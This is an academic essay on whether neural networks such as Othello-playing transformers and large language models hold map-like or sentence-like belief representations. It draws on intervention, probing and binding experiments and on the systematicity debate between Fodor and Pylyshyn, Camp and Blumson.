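The Othello board is an easier case than a landscape because it has natural units. When researchers change d4 from "yours" to "mine" in the network's activations, the network predicts the moves that would be legal if only d4 had changed. This is close to Henry's case. The network loses one belief-like state and gains another, and nearly everything else stays the same. The separation is not perfect, since erasing one pawn in Karvonen's chess networks made the represented positions of other pawns less distinct.

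This result undermines one step in the argument of Ramsey and colleagues. They infer that no separate state represents any one proposition, because each weight and unit contributes to many propositions. Each number in the Othello network's activations also contributes to many squares. Yet each state of each square has its own direction, and adding a multiple of that direction to the activations changes mainly that square. A code spread over all the units can therefore still have parts that one can change separately.

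A question like the one about Clouseau can have an answer too. Suppose a move is legal for two reasons, because it captures discs along a row and along a diagonal. Did the network predict the move because of the row, the diagonal or both? The experiments on rule-based neurons suggest that different neurons respond, at least in part, to different reasons, so researchers could test this by switching off each group in a position where both reasons apply.

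Different Othello networks also share a feature that we can describe without mentioning beliefs. Researchers have found linear directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" in networks of different depths and in networks trained on different versions of the rules. This is some evidence against the claim that networks with the same information have no such feature in common, though Networks A and B were far smaller and nobody looked for directions in them this way.

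Ramsey and colleagues could answer that all this concerns the wrong kind of state. Henry keeps his belief about the keys while he sleeps, and Networks A and B store their propositions in the weights. The Othello network's board state exists only while the network processes a game. In Chalmers's terms, it is active rather than stored. The network stores something like the rules of the game, and changing one square does not show that it stores those rules separately. Single-square interventions therefore support the view that a neural network can have separate active beliefs. Testing for separate stored beliefs would require changing a model's weights so that it located one city elsewhere, then checking that it still located other cities where it had before.

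The interventions only remove an objection to the idea that a network's states could be beliefs, whether map-like or sentence-like, and still aren't evidence for maps over sentences.

### Believing everything the map implies

Most people who know that there are eight planets also believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. They are unlikely to store a sentence for each number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the map account may avoid this problem, because a simple map of the solar system represents all these facts at once.

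But the same feature seems to give the owner of a map far too many beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues observe that Henry might learn that his keys are in the refrigerator without coming to believe that they aren't in his jacket, and might keep searching the bedroom. A single map shows the keys in only one place, so to explain Henry's search, the map account has to appeal to a second, outdated map or to a failure to consult the updated one.

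Othello provides a more extreme case. A position, together with whose turn it is, determines whether Black can force a win. If Black can force a win from a certain position, then Black can do so in every possible situation with that position. If believing something means ruling out all the situations in which it is false, a network that believes that the board is in that position also believes that Black can force a win. That is absurd for a network trained on random games, which never had to learn anything about winning.

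Stalnaker faces a similar problem with mathematics. All mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so on his view the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 would have the same content as the belief that the cosine of 0 is 1. He replies that mathematical beliefs are about sentences, for example that the sentence "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers have followed him. Even if he is right about mathematics, the reply would not help with the Othello network, because the network has no sentences about winning to form beliefs about.

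A better answer starts from the argument's first premise, that a belief that p needs a state with the right content and the right role. Even if the map implies p, something must be able to extract p from the map and use it. For example, after further training, the Othello network of Vafa, Chang and colleagues did well at telling which colour had more discs on the board, so much of the necessary information was probably there already. But before that training the network only predicted legal moves, which does not require the count, so it would be odd to say it had believed all along that Black was ahead.

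Defenders of inner sentences also need to explain beliefs that nobody stores, and they often say that people implicitly believe whatever they can swiftly derive from what they store. Someone who stores the sentence "There are eight planets" can swiftly derive that there are fewer than nine. If the map account also limits beliefs to what someone can readily extract, the planet example no longer clearly favors it. What someone believes would then depend on both the map and the processes that read it, just as it depends on both the sentences and the rules of inference on the rival account.

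"Swiftly" is a matter of degree in people. One could make it somewhat more precise for a transformer, because only a fixed number of layers remain after the board state appears. If those layers compute and use a fact about the board, that fact is a better candidate for a belief of the network than one a researcher has to work out from the probe's readings.

### Does the board state do the job of a belief?

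Philosophers disagree about what beliefs do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal relations that many of them accept. Typically, perceiving something causes beliefs about it, reflecting on beliefs causes further beliefs that follow from them, believing that an action would bring about a desired result causes an intention to do it, and believing something leads to asserting it when there is reason to be sincere.

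The Othello network has rough counterparts for the first two. The moves it receives cause its internal board state, and later layers use that state to compute which moves are legal. But the network has no obvious desires or intentions, and a predicted move is not an assertion about the board. How much this matters depends on how much one requires of a belief. Some bacteria have inner magnets that guide them towards deep water with little oxygen. Fred Dretske held that these bacteria represent the direction of a safe environment but don't literally have beliefs. He thought that to have beliefs, a creature needs an integrated set of such representations, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour. The Othello network is closer to this description than the bacteria are. Dretske regarded the question of exactly how rich the set must be as a dispute about what the word "belief" covers.

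In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that a belief-like representation in a language model should be accurate, coherent and uniform, and that the model should use it. All four conditions are matters of degree. They are meant for an inner label that marks sentences as true or false, such as a direction in activation space. A board state has no separate label of this kind, since the network treats d4 as yours just by having "yours" at d4. Herrmann and Levinstein note that it might also be worth studying how a model represents possibilities themselves. Their conditions are easy to adapt to board states.

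Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise, beliefs could not help explain its success. The mine/yours probes easily meet this condition, but a high score can mislead when some other property coincides with truth in the data. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a sentence to be true. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". In Othello, the misleading property would be the colour each disc had when a player placed it, but the mine/yours probes are far more accurate than a predictor that ignores flips.

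Coherence requires consistency and also the same verdict on sentences that mean the same thing, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". In Othello, the equivalent of two such sentences is two orders of moves that lead to the same position. The compression test compares the moves a network predicts after each order. The network trained on random games nearly always passed, and the one trained on human games never did, but the test didn't compare probe readings. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the readings to extend to logical combinations, such as "d4 is yours and e4 is mine". A researcher can combine the readings for the two squares, but that doesn't show that the network combines them.

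Uniformity means that the same way of decoding works across different subjects. If a model marked truth along one direction but reversed it for some subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as two ways of decoding. By this standard, "mine" and "yours" are better labels for an Othello network's states than "black" and "white", because decoding by colour has to reverse after every move. But Othello is a single small subject, so the network can't show whether one format could serve for beliefs about cities, numbers and people.

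The interventions matter most for the last condition, use. Herrmann and Levinstein say that use is easier to test for board states than for beliefs. When the represented state of d4 changes, we know which moves should change. In a language model, we often don't know what effect a changed belief should have, because that depends on everything else the model is doing. A model whose goal is to inform and one whose goal is to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs, but they would produce different statements.

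The Othello network's board state is easy to test because it has only one function, predicting moves, but this also weakens the case that it is a belief. A person who believes that a corner is open can use that belief to take the corner, warn a friend or lose on purpose. The experiments show that the board state meets the condition of use for predicting moves, but they don't show that it could contribute to anything else without further training.

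### Representations without settled dispositions

Conversational language models have a much wider range of behaviour, but their behaviour is harder to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that nearly every theory of belief and desire involves inner representations, dispositions to act, or both. They consider five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation: inner states must carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models satisfy all five, and the Othello network is one of their main examples.

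They are much less sure about dispositions to act. They say the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for pursuit of goals to be the best explanation. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive, because it resembles following a plan, but not decisive. Millière and Buckner explain the worry about belief. If a model's answer changes with the wording of the prompt, it is doubtful that a stable belief lies behind the answer.

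The Othello network's board state is well understood, but the network uses it for only one task. There is less evidence that a single stable state guides the many tasks language models can perform.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from behaviour instead. They argue that we reliably recognize when someone answers a question and should apply the same practice to language models. On their view, answering a question involves beliefs and intentions, so a model that answers questions has them. Millière and Buckner explain that this argument needs no evidence about a model's inner workings. If it succeeds, it shows that language models have beliefs but doesn't show their format, since an answer in English can come from a map as easily as from an inner sentence.

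Chalmers proposes ascribing generalized propositional attitudes, which leave aside features specific to human belief and desire. Millière and Buckner call this a middle path. After each move, one could report that the Othello network represents d4 as yours, e4 as mine, and so on for all 64 squares. Each report would contain a "that" clause or something equivalent and would help explain the moves the network predicts. The reports would not imply that the network contains 64 sentences or that it has beliefs in the ordinary sense, which would require its states to play a richer role.

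Researchers could give the board state a richer role by training a network to play Othello either to win or to lose, depending on a token at the start of the game. They could then change a single square of the board represented in its activations. If the same change led to a better move for winning in one case and for losing in the other, the board state would combine with different goals, as beliefs combine with different desires. Karvonen's skill direction is loosely similar, but it represents how well the players are playing, not the network's goal.

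## Systematicity and the case for a language of thought

Even if a map-like state can be a belief, human beliefs might still be inner sentences. The best-known argument that they are starts from systematicity, the pattern that a thinker able to have some thoughts can also have others built from the same parts. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Thought also seems to be productive, meaning that people could keep having new thoughts without limit if time and memory allowed.

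In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used both features against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human thought is systematic and productive.
2. The best explanation is that mental representations have constituents that recur in other representations, and that mental processes respond to how these constituents are arranged.
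3. A neural network either lacks such representations and processes, or has them because it implements a language of thought.
4. So neural networks are not an alternative to the language of thought as a theory of the mind.

*Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma for connectionists. They lack an adequate theory of the mind if their networks can't explain systematicity, and they lack a rival theory if the networks explain it by implementing a language of thought.

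### What constituents explain

Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that native speakers who can say "John loves the girl" can also say "the girl loves John", unlike a traveller who has only memorized the first sentence from a phrase book. They think the same holds for thoughts. If the thought that John loves the girl has separate parts for John, loving and the girl, then anyone who can think it already has everything needed to think that the girl loves John.

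Mental representations need parts, and the thinker's mental processes also have to respond to those parts. Take the inference from "it is raining and it is cold" to "it is raining". In what Fodor and Pylyshyn call a classical architecture, a single rule takes any symbol of the form "P and Q" and produces P. The rule works just as well for a conjunction the thinker has never met. In the networks they had in mind, one unit might stand for the whole conjunction and another for its first half. Activity in one leads to activity in the other only because the two went together during training, so the network would have to learn every such inference separately.

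To explain productivity, a theory must also show how a finite mind can produce an unlimited number of thoughts from a limited stock of parts. The usual solution is a rule that applies to its own output, as in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that people have this unlimited capacity, because hardly anyone can understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this sentence overloads memory, and that people easily understand others with just as many clauses. They add that one can give a Turing machine more tape without changing its program, but adding units to a network changes the network itself. This applies less clearly to transformers, which compute more activation vectors for a longer input without changing their weights.

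But nobody has infinitely many thoughts, so productivity is an idealization. Blumson notes that someone can think of Annette's father and of her father's father, but that after enough repetitions the thought becomes too long to have. Defenders of the language of thought therefore often rely on systematicity alone.

### Whether networks must lack constituents

Connectionists had tried to give networks structured representations before Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, cite several of these attempts and conclude that structured representation can't be the main point of disagreement. Smolensky's tensor products, which bind a filler to a role by multiplication, came out of the same effort.

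*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes two further replies. In 1993, Chalmers pointed out that everyone in the debate agrees that a network can implement a classical architecture. Such a network still has the basic features that supposedly prevent networks from being systematic, so the argument would show that a classical architecture isn't systematic when it runs on a network, which is absurd. Robert Hadley observed in 1997 that a classical architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity either, because a programmer could write one that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". If a theory has to make systematicity inevitable, then classical theories fail as well as network theories.

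These replies leave it open whether any particular network is systematic. Russin and colleagues think that many current networks are still worse than people at combining familiar parts in new ways, but that others have plausibly caught up. They describe two ways to improve this ability in a network. One is to build helpful biases into its architecture, and the other is to train it on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn. They suggest that training a large language model on ordinary text is partly a case of the second.

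Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept that result and still ask why human thought should be systematic in every domain if training has to produce systematicity each time. A connectionist would have to explain what in people's experience or brain architecture makes the outcome so reliable. This is a fair demand, but Hadley's point implies that a classical theorist also has to explain why evolution or learning produced a systematic program instead of an unsystematic one.

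### Maps have reusable parts too

The map account challenges a different step in the argument, the one from constituents to sentences. According to Blumson, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson hold that a map-like mind would explain systematicity and productivity at least as well as a language-like one. Anyone who can understand a map on which the Melbourne suburb of Collingwood is east of Fitzroy can also understand one on which Fitzroy is east of Collingwood. People can understand any number of maps they have never seen.

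Camp agrees that maps with a fixed stock of markers are systematic and productive. In a seating chart, for example, the markers are names and the locations are chairs. Anyone who can read a chart with Ann at the head of the table and Bob by the door can also read one with the two swapped. If this is enough for systematicity, the systematicity of thought is no reason to think that people have sentences in their heads.

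Blumson accepts that maps are systematic and productive, but denies that they explain systematicity differently from sentences. He asks what about sentences explains it. In 1987, Fodor described the language of thought hypothesis as the claim that mental formulas have other mental formulas as parts, and that these parts are "transportable", meaning the same part can occur in many formulas. The French flag shows why the parts have to be transportable. Its three colours stand for liberty, equality and fraternity, but understanding it doesn't help anyone understand another flag, because these parts don't recur elsewhere. Maps do have transportable parts. A map of Sydney is part of maps of New South Wales, Australia and the world, and a cartographer could mistakenly put it in Africa.

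Transportable parts don't explain productivity on their own. If a language had infinitely many names and predicates, and every sentence consisted of one of each, someone who had learned 30 names and 20 predicates would understand only 600 sentences. A speaker with a finite vocabulary can exceed any such limit only if the language has a recursive rule, such as the rule for "the father of", which turns a term for a person into a term for that person's father.

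Blumson finds recursive rules in maps as well. On a contour map, adjacent lines represent heights a fixed interval apart. A reader who knows the height of one small ring, and can tell whether the ground rises or falls, can work out the height of the ring around it, then of the next, and so on for any number of rings. He concludes that maps and sentences explain productivity and systematicity in the same way, by compositional and recursive structure. The map account would then support Fodor's conclusion about structure instead of competing with it.

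However, he adds that maps have another source of productivity, their scale. A map with only two markers can represent infinitely many distances between two towns, since any change in the gap between the markers represents a different distance. The reader needs to apply the scale only once, so this doesn't require recursion. If thought is map-like, it might therefore be compositional throughout but only partly recursive.

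Camp argued in an earlier paper that maps combine their parts differently from sentences because the arrangement of markers resembles the arrangement of the things they represent. Blumson replies that resemblance explains why people adopt maps but has no bearing on the syntax or semantics of maps. Two populations could use languages with the same grammar, one by convention and the other because their psychology leaves them no choice.

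Camp answers Blumson in her 2018 paper. She agrees that a formal theory of how a map's content depends on its parts is enough to account for systematicity and productivity, but she doesn't think it shows that maps have the same structure as language. Family trees also have recursive rules, but they can represent only descent. Maps can similarly represent only where things are, while predication has almost no such limit.

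Camp is right that having a compositional theory doesn't settle how the parts combine, and Blumson is right that the map reply leaves a large part of Fodor's conclusion intact. Whether systematicity supports a language of thought depends on what the term covers. If it covers any system with reusable parts and rules for combining them, the argument from systematicity may succeed, but maps then count as languages of thought. If it covers only systems with something like subjects and predicates, the argument needs more than systematicity, because family trees and seating charts are systematic too. Systematicity by itself doesn't favour inner sentences over inner maps on either reading.

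A better test would be the range of things a thinker can combine. A seating chart is systematic only about people and chairs, while a sentence can link a person with a chair, a promise or a prime number. Camp even rejects the common view that "Julius Caesar was a prime number" is too absurd to express a thought. Systematicity across nearly every subject would therefore be evidence for something like predication, or for a mind with many formats and some way to connect them.

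### Counting boards

An Othello network's representation of the board labels each of the 64 squares as empty or as occupied by one of the two players. Of the 192 pairings of a square with a label, 60 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 188 occur in play, because the four middle squares are never empty. Choosing one of these labels for every square gives 3⁶⁰ × 2⁴, or about 6.8 × 10²⁹, boards. Some of these can't be reached in a legal game, but training can still have included only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. The interventions by Li and colleagues also succeeded on boards that no game can reach.

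A phrase book could provide this apparently enormous capacity to recombine parts. The network has to learn only 188 entries, all of which occur repeatedly in 20 million games. If it learned each entry separately and then held 64 of them at once, it could represent every one of those boards. The interventions on unreachable boards don't rule this out, because they put familiar entries in an unfamiliar combination, and each unreachable board differed from a real position on only one square.

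Systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense requires the entries to be connected. The ability to represent d4 as yours would have to come with the ability to represent d4 as mine, because both representations use the same part for d4. Gareth Evans's toy language with ten names and ten predicates raises the same question, since speakers could have learned its 100 sentences one by one. Russin and colleagues describe Evans's test, which is to teach the speakers a new name in a single sentence and check whether they understand it with the other nine predicates.

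Researchers could do something similar with an Othello network. They could add a new token, z, as a second name for g7, and train only its vector, leaving all the other weights fixed. They would train it only on predicting the move right after someone plays z, when the disc on g7 is always "yours" for the player about to move. They would then test the network's prediction one move later, when the disc has become "mine" unless the opponent has captured it. A network with one reusable vehicle for the square should do well. A network with separate entries for "g7 is yours" and "g7 is mine" might learn to use z for only one of them.

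Passing the test would show that the network's abilities are connected, but the network would still be systematic only within narrow limits. It can swap the labels on two squares, much as a speaker can swap the names in "John loves Mary". But John and Mary can each fill either role in that sentence, while a square can't serve as a label. The representation also isn't productive, because the number of possible boards is finite, though very large, and the network cannot represent a ninth row.

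### Evans's generality constraint

Evans proposed a stricter condition, known as the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that a is F, they must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of, and that b is F, for every b they can think about. Fodor treats the systematicity of thought as an empirical fact that needs explaining, whereas Evans holds that a state that doesn't meet the constraint isn't a thought.

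Within its small domain, the Othello network comes close to satisfying Evans's generality constraint, provided the connections among its entries are confirmed. Researchers haven't shown that it can represent d4 as empty, but "d4 is empty" makes sense, so on Evans's view a thinker with the concepts of d4 and emptiness should be able to think it.

Karvonen's chess networks are a harder case because they represent two kinds of thing, the pieces on the board and the skill of the players. There is no evidence that they can combine the two and represent a particular knight as skilled. Many philosophers wouldn't count this against the networks, because they apply the constraint only to combinations that make sense, and a skilled knight arguably doesn't. Blumson similarly argues that systematicity doesn't require people who can think about green paint and innate ideas to be able to think about innate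 paint. If the constraint isn't restricted in this way, as Camp holds, the missing combination suggests that the networks have separate formats for pieces and for skill.

### Whether thought is as systematic as language

The generality constraint may be a condition on thought, and Fodor had a quick argument that people meet it. He reasoned that language is systematic and its function is to express thought, so thought must be at least as systematic as language.

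This would follow if each sentence expressed a different thought, but "Mary sold Bob the car" and "Bob bought the car from Mary" arguably express the same one. If several sentences can express the same thought, we can't infer how thoughts recombine from how sentences do. Some sentences might also not express any thought that their speakers can have.

Another version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument assumes that understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. But people also learn to understand maps, diagrams and musical scores, each with its own rules of combination. By the same reasoning, reading a map would show that thoughts recombine the way markers on a map do. Anyone who draws this conclusion only for language has to explain why language is special. Language can express more than a map can, but the argument doesn't depend on how much a medium can express.

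Language may not be perfectly systematic either. The philosopher Zoltán Szabó asks whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch" and "without an hour". They do in the thin sense that they know the words and the grammar, but they probably don't in a richer sense that requires some idea of what would make the phrases apply to anything.

People can't tell by introspection whether their own thought is fully systematic. Any thought we test ourselves with is one we can have, so we will never find a gap this way, just as we never catch the refrigerator light off when we open the door. A baboon may be able to think about bananas and about dominant males but not think that a banana is a dominant male, and it would find no gap either if it could run the same test on itself.

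These doubts concern the claim that thought can recombine ideas without limit, and the case for sentences over maps depends on something close to that claim. They cast little doubt on the ordinary cases. We don't meet people who can think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John, and any theory of thought has to explain why. But a mind that recombined ideas freely within each of several subjects, and with more effort between them, would fit this everyday evidence about as well as one that recombined them without limit.

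### Implementing a language of thought

If the network's activations consist of square vectors bound to label vectors, as the factored probe of Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg suggests, Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the network implements a classical architecture and so is no counterexample to their argument. They hold that the same system can be a network at one level of description and a symbol processor at another.

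But they require more than a successful factoring. A classical architecture needs both representations with constituents and processes that are sensitive to those constituents. A probe provides evidence only about the representations, and that evidence is weak, since a similar probe almost perfectly read a code that had no shared labels. A model can also meet one requirement without the other. Lepori and colleagues could decode word grids from language models, but the models could rarely use those grids for a new task.

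In Othello, a process sensitive to constituents would respond to "yours" in the same way wherever it occurred. The same mechanism would make a disc available for capture whether "yours" was bound to d4 or g7. Researchers could test this by identifying the shared "yours" vector on only a few squares, then blocking the later layers' response to it. If the process is sensitive to constituents, captures should fail all over the board. If they failed only on the squares used to identify the vector, the network would be processing "yours" differently on different squares, even though researchers describe it with one label.

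The existing evidence mostly points the other way. Many of the neurons that help find legal moves respond to whole pairings on particular squares, and the network may have learned each of these patterns separately. If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about separately learned inferences would apply to them. But these neurons account for only part of the network's behaviour, so a more general mechanism could exist alongside them.

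The label on d4 counts as a constituent of a tensor product if the network itself recovers the label and acts on it, but not if only the researchers' probe recovers it. The label can be a constituent even though no single number in the product belongs to d4, because a computer can also spread a symbol over many memory cells. It doesn't have to be a separate physical part, as the word "black" is in a written sentence.

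Even if the network passed all these tests, it might have implemented a map. A procedure that follows a line of squares until it meets a disc of the player's own colour is sensitive to constituents and their arrangement, and it works anywhere on the board, but the arrangement is spatial. To show that the network had implemented something more like a language, researchers would need to find processes that depend on a form that recurs across different subjects, as the rule for "P and Q" does. Such processes would do little to help a network play Othello.

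Fodor and Pylyshyn also regard an implementation of a classical architecture as unimportant for psychology, because the theory of thought would stay the same. That doesn't follow if the symbolic description is only approximately true. A theory that mentions only separate symbols doesn't predict the interference between squares whose vectors overlap. Yet Fodor and Pylyshyn count any level at which states encode properties of the world as cognitive, and the overlapping vectors do this. A network could therefore implement symbols well enough to be systematic and still differ from a classical architecture in ways that matter to psychologists.

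### From networks to human minds

If researchers found an Othello network that used a map and was systematic within its domain, this would prove that a map-like format is sufficient for some systematic behaviour. It would not be evidence that people think in maps, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, speakers who had memorized all 100 sentences of Evans's toy language would understand the same sentences as speakers who had learned its 20 words.

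Showing that a different format is sufficient for some behaviour can still weaken the case for a language of thought. Defenders have often called the language of thought "the only game in town", and an inference to the best explanation is weaker when there are good alternatives. A working network with a different format would be an alternative, at least for the behaviour it reproduces. But an Othello network reproduces very little of what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain. It combines squares with labels, whereas people combine almost anything they can think about. Large language models cover a much wider range, but researchers know far less about the format of their representations.

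The way a network learns also limits the comparison. The Othello network learned from 20 million games, while a person can start playing after hearing the rules once and could easily carry on with a ten-by-ten board. The network's systematic behaviour may therefore have a different explanation from a person's.

As Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, a network can implement either kind of architecture, so knowing that brains are networks of neurons doesn't tell us how their representations are organized. Findings about artificial networks therefore may not carry over to brains directly.

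Researchers have to study people to learn which format people use. Evans's approach was to look at which abilities people acquire or lose together. If players who had trouble with one square had trouble with it under every label, that would suggest they have a single representation of the square. Networks could provide precise predictions for such studies. A network with a map and a network with a list of facts should make different mistakes when researchers damage them or overload them with long games, and psychologists could check which pattern is closer to the mistakes of human players. So far, the Othello experiments have compared networks with the rules of the game, not with human players.

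## Named individuals, negation and generality

Suppose a guard learns that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, but not who or where. A sentence can express exactly this, but as Camp points out, a map can't, because it can represent the person only by putting a marker at some more or less specific location. "Everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun" is just as hard to map. A mapmaker could put a gun marker on every red-shirt marker and trust the reader to infer that there are no other red shirts, but the map would still place all these people somewhere.

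People have beliefs of both kinds, so the map account has to explain them. Sentences and maps both have reusable parts, so we could not use systematicity to choose between them, but we might be able to use differences in what each can express.

### General facts on a map

In Othello, "at least one corner is mine" is a general fact. The four corners can be mine, yours or empty in 3⁴ = 81 ways, and at least one corner is mine in 65 of them. A diagram of the corners shows one of these 65, so it is more specific than the sentence. Similarly, "every disc in the top row is mine" is true of 2⁸ = 256 different rows, because each square can be either mine or empty.

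A defender of the map account can reply that a thinker may have many maps, and so could have all 65 as alternatives. This fits the view of propositions as sets of possible situations. But 65 separate beliefs would contradict each other, so something has to mark the maps as alternatives, and whatever does this works like the word "or". Storing a separate probability for each square doesn't help, because it loses any connection between the corners.

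Camp accepts that markers on a map can imitate some logical words. Stripes or flashing lights could show that a region is either one thing or another. A solid colour could mark the "if" part of a conditional and stripes the "then" part. She argues that this works because of what the markers mean, not how the map combines them. In language, "or" can join any two sentences, including sentences that already contain "or". A mapmaker who wanted to add a second, unrelated pair of alternatives would need another pattern to show which alternatives go together.

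Maps can contain other maps to some degree. Camp mentions computer maps on which the icon for a building expands into a map of its interior. One could also draw an inset labelled "where Ann thinks things are", and inside it another for where Ann thinks Bob thinks they are. But the inset relies on a verbal label to attribute the beliefs to Ann, and it covers only her beliefs about locations.

Predicting Othello moves doesn't require a network to represent named individuals, negation or generality, but predicting ordinary text does. Language models can answer questions that involve "someone", "everyone" and "unless", so researchers can look for representations of these meanings in the models' activations.

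### What a story makes true

If a chest contains only a key and you take the key out, the chest is empty, even if nobody says so. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, examined whether language models represent such consequences. (This is Belinda Li, not the Li of the Othello experiments.) They tested BART and T5 on two kinds of text. Alchemy consists of instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and TextWorld consists of transcripts of text-based games with keys, doors and chests.

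The researchers trained the models to continue these texts, then trained linear probes to classify propositions such as contains(chest, key). In TextWorld a proposition could be true, false or unknown, because the player might not have explored everything. The table gives results for T5. An entity, such as a beaker, counts as correct only if the probe classified every proposition about it correctly, and a whole state only if the probe made no mistakes.

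| | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The improvement for single beakers is modest. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that giving a language model the true states during training improved both its predictions of states in Alchemy and its language modelling. So ordinary training probably leaves much of the state untracked.

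An intervention by Li, Nye and Andreas provides better evidence. They took two texts that began with the same beakers. Text A ended with an instruction to empty the first beaker, and text B with one to empty the second. They replaced text A's activations for the description of the second beaker with those from text B, so that the combined activations should represent both beakers as empty. With these activations, 75% of T5's continuations were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 38% and 29% for the original texts. Millière and Buckner regard this as tentative evidence that the model represents the state of the things a text describes.

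In Alchemy, the information about each beaker was mostly in the vectors for the words that first described it. This resembles a set of record cards, one for each beaker, more than a map, because nothing in the result depends on relations among the cards. The probes also couldn't have detected whether the model represents "either/or" information. If the key is known only to be in the chest or the drawer, the labels mark both "the key is in the chest" and "the key is in the drawer" as unknown and lose the fact that one of them is true. Li, Nye and Andreas note that their tasks involve no interesting quantification (the use of words such as "all" and "some").

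### Tags that link names to attributes

If a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a model that reads it has to keep track of who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this with "binding IDs". These are vectors that work like matching luggage tags:

Alice + tag 1, France + tag 1, Bob + tag 2, Thailand + tag 2.

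More precisely, each tag is a pair of vectors, one for the name and one for the attribute. The vector for the k-th attribute a is

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k),

where f(a) represents the attribute and b(k) is its tag. In Othello, a single sum of squares and labels could not record which label belonged to which square. Addition works here because the model has separate vectors for the four words, so each tag stays with its word.

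To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the first and second tags, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries. LLaMA-30B's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because it now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on the names as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt describe the model as "believing" whichever pairing fits its answers, but say this is only a convenient notation.

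The tags also transferred between subjects. On a task with three people and three countries, where chance was 33%, the model scored 88% when the researchers replaced its tags with average tags from the same task. It scored 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and only 47% with tags from a task about short biographies. At least some of the tags are therefore reusable parts that don't depend on the subject, which the Othello experiments could not have shown. There are exceptions, including a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

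This is good evidence that the models represent pairings separately from the items they pair, one of the properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues associate with a language of thought. It is weaker evidence that they represent predicates. A tag marks two items as belonging together, as a numbered pin on a map matches an entry in the key. "Alice hired Bob" and "Bob hired Alice" relate the same two people, so a model needs more than a shared tag to represent who hired whom. The main tasks had only one relation each and a different kind of word in each role, so they don't test whether the models can do this.

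The tags also differ from words. Feng and Steinhardt could mix two tags to get a new one that worked, but the model confused tags whose vectors were too close together. Millière and Buckner count binding IDs as evidence that transformers can compute systematically over vectors with hidden compositional structure, but they consider it an open question whether this amounts to a language of thought.

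*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) later tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that models combine three methods. Suppose a text lists several foods with their boxes, and the jam comes second. To find the jam's box, a model can use order and retrieve the second box, or it can use the word "jam" itself, as *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) explains. The third method uses a direct pointer to the answer.

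The order-based method works well for items at the beginning and end of a list but becomes unreliable in the middle. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. A classical rule for combining symbols would work equally well anywhere in the list.

### Seven boxes and no map

Binding is harder when entities change state. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". The models had to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

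The researchers trained probes on the activations for the last word before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, probes trained to locate every object were right for less than 30% of the objects mentioned, where chance was about 12%. Probes trained to detect whether an object was in the box the question was about were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. The model apparently gathers the relevant information from the text once the question specifies a box, rather than keeping an up-to-date layout of all the boxes.

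In the Othello network, by contrast, a single vector represents the whole board. The difference makes sense, because nearly any part of the board may matter for the next move, whereas only Box 1 matters for a question about Box 1. CodeLlama's results for boxes also seem to conflict with the results for beakers. But BART and T5 can process a text in both directions, so the vectors for a beaker's first description can already reflect later instructions, whereas CodeLlama processes text only from left to right.

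If a model searches earlier statements to answer each question, it is using the text more like a list of sentences than like a map. Logically, "Remove the jar from Box 2" should cancel only the link between the jar and Box 2, but Tang and colleagues found that the model instead attaches a tag to the word "jar" that makes it less likely to name the jar as the content of any box. When they erased this tag from the vector for the object, the model often named the object again. Erasing it from the vector for the box number made no difference.

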